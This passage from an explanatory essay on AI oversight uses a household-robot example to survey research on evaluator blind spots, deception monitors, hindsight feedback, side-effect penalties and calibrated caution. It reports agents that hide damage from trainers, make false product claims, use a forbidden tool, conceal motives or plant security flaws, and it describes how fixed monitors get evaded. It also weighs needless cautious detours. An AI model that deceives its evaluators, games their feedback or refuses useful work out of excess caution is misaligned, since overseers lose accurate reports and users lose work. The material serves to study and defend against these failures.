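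They propose building the covering model from a *foundation model*, a large AI system trained on broad data. Its internal activity would serve as the features, and a second version of it would represent the evaluator's beliefs. The designer would fit a linear function that predicts the evaluator's scores from the second version's activity, then apply the same function to the first version's activity as it processes the complete run.

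The second version must have the same blind spots as the evaluator. If the evaluator lacks information but would understand it, the designer can give the model only what the evaluator saw. In the house, this would mean fitting the reward function to footage from the trainer's armchair and then applying it to the robot's full record. If the evaluator sees everything but misunderstands some of it, the task is harder. Lang and Forré suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a prompt may change what a model outputs without changing what it represents internally.

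The proposal also needs a capable enough model whose internal features translate linearly into human ones, and a varied enough set of observations. In particular, the trainer must recognise each kind of bad feature at least some of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than noticing all the damage, but the proposal still doesn't cover kinds of damage that the trainer never recognises. The paper contains no experiments, so it remains open whether any existing model meets these conditions.

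### When an agent can learn the evaluator's mistakes

An agent that knows about damage could report it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examine whether feedback can train an agent to do so honestly. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct.

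Their first theorem concerns evaluators who make *learnable mistakes*. An evaluator makes such mistakes when the agent's best guess about the truth, based on what it observes during training, differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict based on the same observations. With such an evaluator, every agent that is fully capable at earning the training reward is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator.

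Suppose the robot answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it damaged the hall floor, and earns 1 point if its answer matches the trainer's verdict. It scratches the floor on every trip, and the trainer finds 5% of the scratches. Answering "yes" earns 0.05 points on average, and answering "no" earns 0.95. A capable robot will therefore answer "no", even though it knows about the scratch.

A trainer who missed 30% of the scratches at random would not cause this problem, because "yes" would still earn 0.7 points. But if the robot could tell when the trainer was looking away, it could earn the full point by answering "no" at those times and "yes" otherwise. Whether the trainer's mistakes are harmless noise or a pattern the agent can learn can therefore depend on how much the agent observes.

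A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that predicts whether code is correct. If a human engineer labels all the training examples correctly, an agent that predicts the truth earns the same reward as one that predicts the engineer's label. Their predictions differ only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method does not favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce either.

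This second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely this is, and real training methods may favour some capable agents over others. The first theorem has a firmer conclusion but needs stronger assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy under every change to its environment, and it must describe the world with the same variables as its developers. Its answer must also affect nothing except its reward, an assumption that a household robot violates whenever its report changes what the trainer does next. Both theorems concern methods that train only on the agent's behaviour, so they leave open whether developers could train honesty by examining an agent's internal workings.

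The first theorem assumes that training rewards agreement with the evaluator, so it doesn't rule out Lang and Forré's approach. They use the evaluator's verdict only as evidence of what the evaluator values, then reward the agent according to what actually happened. A robot trained this way would lose 10 points for scratching the hall boards even if the trainer never objected there. But the training system would need a record of the run that reveals the scratch. Friedl and colleagues consider facts that the developers can't observe, so the training reward can't directly depend on them.

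Their second theorem points to a problem that could also affect belief models. Suppose a designer fits one model in which the trainer can see into the hall and another in which they can't. If the robot never scratches the hall floor during training, both models predict that the trainer will say nothing, so the feedback can't show which is right. To find out, the designer would have to check what the trainer can see or gather new observations of the hall.

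## Inspecting unseen effects and withholding the assumption of safety

The simplest way to inspect the hall is to walk in and look at the floor. This can resolve ambiguity that more feedback from the living room would leave unchanged. Designers can also have the robot stop recording floors as safe when nobody has looked at them. Inspections take up the trainer's time, and caution about unjudged floors makes the robot take some detours.

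### Comparing the floor before and after

Photographs taken just before and after each crossing show which crossing caused a scratch, because a scratch that appears only in the second photograph must be new. A program can mark the areas that differ, so the trainer has to judge the scratch but not search for it. For a software agent, the equivalent is a list of every file, record and setting that changed during the task, whether or not those changes appear in the agent's log. A video replay also shows how the damage happened, but it takes longer to review than photographs and leaves out whatever the camera missed.

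Two photographs can show that something changed without showing whether the robot caused it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in automatic penalties for changing the environment. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the penalties compared the present with the starting state, two of the three tested made the agent take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is an irreversible change. Similarly, a trainer who blames the robot for every difference between two photographs could teach it to shut the dog out of the hall.

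Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted causes a different problem. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Under most versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back, so the vase broke as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing what happens after the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped only that action, and following both cases forward to catch delayed damage. A household can approximate this by photographing the hall before and after each crossing, and also on days when the robot stays out, to see how often scratches appear anyway.

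### Choosing trips by lottery

Nobody will compare photographs of every trip, so someone has to choose which trips to inspect. Suppose the trainer inspects a damaging trip with probability a and a harmless trip with probability b. If a fraction d of all trips do damage, the share of inspected trips that show damage is

da / [da + (1 − d)b].

This equals d whenever a and b are the same. A lottery makes them the same because the draw doesn't depend on what happened during the trip.

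If a trainer inspects only when something seems wrong, a is much larger than b and depends on how noticeable the damage is. The table compares the two approaches for 200 trips over each floor, assuming that every trip does damage and every inspection finds it. In the second approach, the trainer is suspicious after 90% of trips over the rug and 5% of trips over the boards.

| | Living-room rug | Varnished boards |
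|---|---|---|
| Trips inspected by lottery (one in ten) | 20 | 20 |
| Average penalty on those trips | 10 | 10 |
| Trips inspected on suspicion | 180 | 10 |
| Average penalty if the other trips count as harmless | 9 | 0.5 |

Inspecting only on suspicion reproduces the original noticeability bias exactly. Leaving out the uninspected trips would give the right answer here, but only because every trip does damage. If the robot rarely damaged the floor, leaving them out would exaggerate the penalty, just as discarding the silent trips does.

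With a lottery, the robot should record uninspected trips as unknown. It could instead record them as zero and divide the average by the inspection rate, which gives the same answer on average. This correction was hard to apply to the witness probability, w, but it is easy here because the designer sets the inspection rate instead of having to estimate it. If the robot recorded zeros without the correction, and only a tenth of trips were inspected, the boards would have an average penalty of 1 and the robot would keep using them.

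The trainer should draw the trips to inspect at random only after they are over. Otherwise the robot might learn to tell which trips will be inspected, and could behave differently on those. The trainer must also look beneath anything the robot has moved, because a photograph of a mat lying on the rug doesn't show the dirt underneath, however the trip was chosen.

Choosing inspections by lottery also doesn't help if the trainer looks at the damage and misses it. If the trainer noticed and recognised scratches no better than in the earlier example, they would find only 40% of those on the inspected trips, and the boards would get a penalty of 4. The total would then be 12 for the hall and 14 for the tiles, so the robot would keep scratching the boards. Inspections change the robot's route only if the trainer finds more than 60% of the scratches, which is a good reason to have a program mark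 the differences between the photographs.

### What it means to find nothing

If the robot damages the boards on a fraction d of its trips, the chance that n random inspections all find nothing is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean inspections, the trainer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the damage rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean inspections put it below about 10%, and 300 put it below about 1%.

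The number of inspections needed depends on the decision. The boards are six steps shorter than the tiles and each scratch counts as 10 steps, so the boards are the better route if they get scratched on fewer than 60% of trips. Four clean inspections are enough to show this, because the exact formula then gives an upper limit of 53% on the scratch rate. If a scratch counted as 100 steps, the rate would have to be below 6%, and showing that would take about 50 clean inspections.

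These figures hold only if an inspection always finds the damage. If it finds only 40% of scratches, the limit rises to about 7.5/n. The inspected trips must also resemble the later ones, so a clean record with light boxes is weak evidence that heavy boxes will cause no damage.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

Judging an action by its results can also help when the damage isn't physical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy in *RLHS*. Someone who rates the advice at the end of the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims influence that guess. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes. In one example, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did.

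Liang and colleagues propose an alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what follows, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. The researchers argue that the simulation can contain errors as long as those errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. The chatbot then gains nothing by misleading anyone about the outcome.

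The researchers tested the finished chatbots on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the item, which the researchers counted as regret. "True utility" was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

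| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings barely differ, so a trainer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

People took part in this test only after training had finished. During training, a language model played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. The simulation also used a table of each product's real features. A simulator for the house would have to include the fact that heavy boxes scratch varnish, or it would show the trainer an unmarked floor. Hindsight therefore helps when someone can observe or simulate the consequences, which may not be possible for a side effect the designers never thought of.

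### A few careful judgments or many cheap ones

An inspection takes longer than a glance from the armchair, so a trainer with limited time has to choose between them. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this kind of trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained a language model to classify answers to standard language tasks, first on less accurate labels from a much smaller model and then on accurate ones. They assigned notional prices of 10 cents to each less accurate label and $1 to each accurate one.

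| Budget | Accuracy with the best mix | Share of cheap labels in that mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

When money is short, buying many cheap labels is best. Once there are enough that learning levels off, it is better to buy accurate ones.

Labels that took little effort to collect were useful in this experiment because they were right more often than not. In the house, recording silence as safe gives the right label for 90% of trips over the rug but only 5% of trips over the boards. On the boards, more of these labels would make the robot more confident in the wrong answer, so they aren't worth collecting even if they take no effort. A sensible trainer would watch the living room casually and save the inspections for the hall. Inspecting one floor more often than another introduces no bias if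 the trainer picks trips at random on each floor and the robot averages the results for each floor separately.

Mallen and Belrose also tried using the accurate labels on the examples where the model was least certain after training on the cheap ones. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257. In the house, this method would send the inspections to the wrong floor, because the trainer's silence has made the robot more certain about the boards than about the rug. Letting the robot choose its own questions has the same problem.

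### A second model that reads the whole record

Another model could do the reading for the trainer. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, which builds on the theorem about deceptive inflation, turns this into a game between two models. The agent does a task and earns a reward based on what an evaluator can see. A second model, the *monitor*, reads the full record of what the agent did and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the *verifier*, checks the monitor's report against the record and gives it a score V. The agent receives

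(visible reward) − λV,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Training rewards the monitor for a high V, so it keeps learning to find new deceptions as the agent changes. The verifier stays fixed.

An ideal verifier gives c points for correctly exposing a deception, zero for correctly reporting that there was none, and −c for anything else. A correct report therefore beats an incorrect one by at least c. Suppose the real verifier's average score for any report can be wrong by up to ε. It might score the correct report too low by ε and the incorrect one too high by ε, so the correct report is sure to stay ahead only if

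ε < c/2.

If this holds and λ is large enough that the expected penalty exceeds anything the agent could gain by deception, then at every equilibrium the monitor reports correctly and the agent does not deceive. This result also assumes that at least one of the truly best policies is honest.

The researchers tested the method on three small language models. In a question-answering task, the agents had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. Ordinary training led them to use it almost every time. Training with the monitor reduced this to 0.0%, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 21% to 38% under the best alternative method for each model. In role-playing tasks where an agent had a mistake or hidden motive to confess, agents trained with the monitor were deceptive in 6% to 9% of cases, compared with 31% to 93% after ordinary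 training.

Adapting the monitor mattered a great deal. When the researchers stopped updating it, deception in the role-playing tasks ranged from 22% to 97%. Under another fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply, as the agent found wordings that the monitor missed and training reinforced them. But the monitor didn't have to be as capable as the agent. A 3-billion-parameter monitor kept an 8-billion-parameter agent's deception rate to 5.6%.

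The verifier mattered just as much. The monitor has to quote the behaviour it objects to and the evidence for it, and a text search checks that both quotations appear in the record. Without this search, the verifier accepted about half of the false accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. The full verifier wrongly rejected 8.8% of valid reports and wrongly accepted 1.9% of invalid ones. From these rates, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* estimates that ε is 0.18c, well within the limit. But ε is the largest error on any possible report, and these rates are averages over test cases, so an unusual report could have a much larger error.

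The text search also limits this method to effects that appear in the record. If the household robot's record lists its movements but contains no pictures of the floor, a monitor can't quote any evidence of a scratch, and the verifier would reject a correct accusation. The experiments also tested for forbidden tools and false statements, not accidental damage.

### Limits on showing the trainer more

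Suppose the trainer is willing to inspect 20 trips a week. This is plenty for two floors. If the robot could also damage door frames, cables, wallpaper and a dozen other things that need separate checks, the trainer might inspect each only once or twice. Even if two inspections find no damage, the damage rate could still be as high as 78%. Checking everything on the same trip means inspecting fewer trips, but it divides the trainer's attention and makes a visible scratch easier to miss.

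More information can even lead to worse decisions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person chooses between two settings for a command. One setting is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. An assistant can show the person a full manual with the exact values or a short summary that identifies only the better setting. The model assumes that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, the person often chooses wrongly when the values are 1 and 0. With the summary, the better setting always has an expected value of 4, so the choice is clearer. For one choice of model parameters, the person gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

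Showing the summary is a case of *observation interference*. An action interferes with observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person more information. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant with exactly the person's goals may have reasons to interfere. It may interfere to make decisions easier. It may also hide options that it knows won't work, such as software versions incompatible with the person's computer, or disguise a choice to learn what the person prefers.

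If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, at least one of the best solutions involves no interference. In one example, logging is off by default and the person has to decide whether to run an experiment after an installation that may have failed. The best assistant switches logging on, whereas the agent trained on approval in the earlier installation example suppressed the errors. The assistant also has no need to hide unworkable options if it can tell the person what it knows. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

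The household trainer might not be able to tell a helpful selection of photographs from a misleading one, so something other than the robot should run the camera and the lottery.

### A penalty for floors nobody has judged

The second remedy needs no inspection. Suppose the trainer can never see into the hall, so nobody has judged the boards. The trainer has disapproved of the rug, giving the rug a penalty of 10, and has explicitly approved of the tiles. The robot now gives every unjudged floor, including the boards, a default penalty p instead of zero.

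| Route | Steps | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-room rug | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Varnished boards, back hall | 8 | p | 8 + p |
| Tiled passage | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Any default above 6 sends the robot along the tiles, which is the right choice. The designer doesn't need to know w or how bad a scratch is.

A default penalty protects unjudged floors only if the robot has an approved alternative, in this case the tiles, which the trainer approved. If nobody had judged the tiles either, their total would be 14 + p, which is always more than the boards' 8 + p. The robot would then take the boards for any default below 7 and the rug for any default above 7, doing damage either way.

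Researchers have proposed more refined defaults for other versions of this problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues sort earlier methods by whether they redesign the reward, restrict the agent's actions or penalise departures from a baseline.

### Locking features until a person releases them

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) restricts which features of the world an agent may change, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. Some features are known to be *free*, meaning the agent may change them, and others are known to be *locked*, meaning it must not. The agent treats all the rest as locked until the user says otherwise, and looks for the best plan that changes no locked features.

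To avoid pestering the user, the agent asks only about features that could affect its plan. It finds these by computing the best plan under different assumptions about what is locked. In the house, it would cross the rug if everything were free, cross the boards if only the rug were locked, and take the tiles if both were locked. It therefore has no reason to ask about the wallpaper.

If the robot can ask about only one feature, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not asking a different question. Before any feedback, asking about the boards risks missing permission to use the rug, which would save 14 − 5 = 9 steps. Asking about the rug risks missing permission to use the boards, which would save 14 − 8 = 6 steps. The robot therefore asks about the rug. If the trainer says no, it can ask about the boards next, and the trainer can answer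 without having seen them scratched.

Sometimes every plan changes something that nobody has given permission to change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents a method for this case that aims to ask as few questions as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

These methods assume that the agent knows how its actions change each feature. A robot can't lock the condition of the varnish if it doesn't know that boxes scratch varnish. It would have to use a cruder rule, such as never pushing a box over a floor unless someone has released that floor.

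### Planning for the worst plausible reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In its example, a robot must reach a target, preferably along dirt paths rather than grass. The designer tests it in places without lava, so the reward function has no term for lava. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the robot should consider it just as likely to be what the designer wanted as the one it received.

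The robot samples many reward functions that fit the evidence. Like the cautious robot in the boards-or-mat case, it then chooses the route with the best worst case:

best route = the route ξ that maximises min over w of (total reward of ξ under w),

where w here stands for a sampled reward function. In the paper's simulations, robots that planned this way avoided lava far more often than robots that took the reward literally, even when their sensors had no category for lava. They did less well when the designer had based the reward on a program that sorted all terrain into the familiar types.

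This method depends on what counts as a tested situation. Krakovna and colleagues object that it assumes the reward is correct for the training environment. The household robot crossed the boards 200 times during training, so the method would treat the boards' low penalty as having passed a thorough test. It would protect the hall only if the designer told the robot that its tests covered just the places the trainer could see.

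Worst-case planning also needs a baseline to compare each option with, because adding a constant to a reward function changes its worst case without changing which options it favours. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot will stay there. A baseline of typical behaviour in training worked best in the paper's tests. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another version, which avoids states whose reward varies widely across the plausible reward functions.

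Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot avoiding everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Penalising lost options

A robot can also be cautious without any judgments from a person, by avoiding actions that close off future possibilities. The *relative reachability* penalty of Krakovna and colleagues is

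(1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state that the robot compares it with, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can reach x from s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

If only the rug and the boards can change permanently, there are four combinations of damaged and undamaged floors. The robot can reach all four at the start. Once it scratches the boards, it can no longer reach the two combinations with intact boards, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. The designer multiplies this by a scaling factor, which must exceed 12 to keep the robot off the boards. If the robot could wash the rug, dirtying it would incur no penalty under this version.

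*Attainable utility preservation* measures side effects using goals instead of states. It gives the robot a set of extra reward functions and penalises it for the average change in how well it could pursue each one. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the correct one, even though nobody has managed to specify it. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner reports that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the extra rewards were random.

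Both penalties passed a test where an agent had to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state, failed because pushing the box in either direction is irreversible. But Krakovna and colleagues chose the scaling factor for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best true performance. Doing this in the house would require someone to already know about the damage.

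Neither penalty measures harm directly, so a permanent scratch that nobody minds counts the same as one that ruins the varnish. The robot's model of the world must also distinguish scratched boards from intact ones. Otherwise, scratching a board doesn't appear to rule out any future options.

### Whether caution is worth six steps

If the boards are robust, a default penalty above 6 makes the robot take 14 − 8 = 6 needless steps on every trip. If the designer estimates that the boards are fragile with probability q, the expected loss from crossing them is 8 + 10q, compared with 14 for the tiles, so the detour is worthwhile on average only if q is above 60%. A designer who thinks most floors are robust would do worse on average by sending the robot around all of them. A robot that detours around everything unfamiliar may also be too slow to be worth having.

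As the possible damage grows, a smaller chance of it justifies the detour. If a ruined floor counted as a loss of 100, a 6% chance of ruining it would justify the detour, and at a loss of 1,000, a 0.6% chance would be enough. Caution makes the most sense for damage that is severe or permanent.

Another argument for caution is that trainers can more easily notice when a robot is too cautious than when it wrongly assumes something is safe. If the box always arrives late, the trainer has a reason to ask why and can then allow the robot to use the hall. If the robot wrongly assumes that the boards are safe, the box arrives early, and the trainer is pleased, doesn't notice the scratches and so does not know to correct the mistake.

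However, a robot that never crosses the boards gives the trainer no crossings to inspect, so the default could last forever. If the trainer knows whether boxes may cross varnish, the easiest solution is to ask. Otherwise, the robot can make a test crossing, and the trainer can inspect the boards afterwards. If crossing damages the boards either every time or never, one reliable inspection is enough to tell which. The test is 18 − 14 = 4 worse than taking the tiles if the boards are fragile, and 6 better on that trip and each later one if they are robust. That makes the test worth the risk of a scratched floor, but it would not be worth risking something irreplaceable.

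### Letting observed damage set the level of caution

Instead of fixing the penalty in advance, a designer could adjust it as damage comes to light. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a descendant of attainable utility preservation. Several overseers score each possible action and a safe fallback action. The penalty Δ is the total difference between the two sets of scores, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of usefulness. After each action, the system updates the weight:

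new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the observed loss (from 0 to 1), α is the loss rate the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. Damage makes the agent more cautious, and a run of safe actions makes it less so. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, provided that the fallback is always safe and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it.

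In a test with 300 programming tasks, a coding agent wrote three solutions to each task. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten weaker overseers scored the solutions without knowing what flaws to look for.

| Method | Flawed solutions used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal, safe solution | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
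| Calibrated, α = 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but limiting flaws to 5% meant giving up about half of the tasks that the unrestrained agent solved.

The system always learned whether the chosen solution contained a flaw, but in the house it would learn only about damage that the trainer witnessed. The update would keep the rate of witnessed damage at or below α, which allows a true rate as high as α/w, where w is the probability that the trainer witnesses the damage. If α and w were both 5%, the robot could scratch the boards on every trip and still meet its target.

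Overman and Bayati extend their proof to noisy observations, but only if the noise averages out to zero. Missed damage violates this condition because it always makes the loss look smaller. If someone inspects a random tenth of trips, finds all the damage on them and counts each case ten times, the errors average out. The guarantee would then apply to the real damage rate, although the robot would take longer to settle because each observation is noisier.
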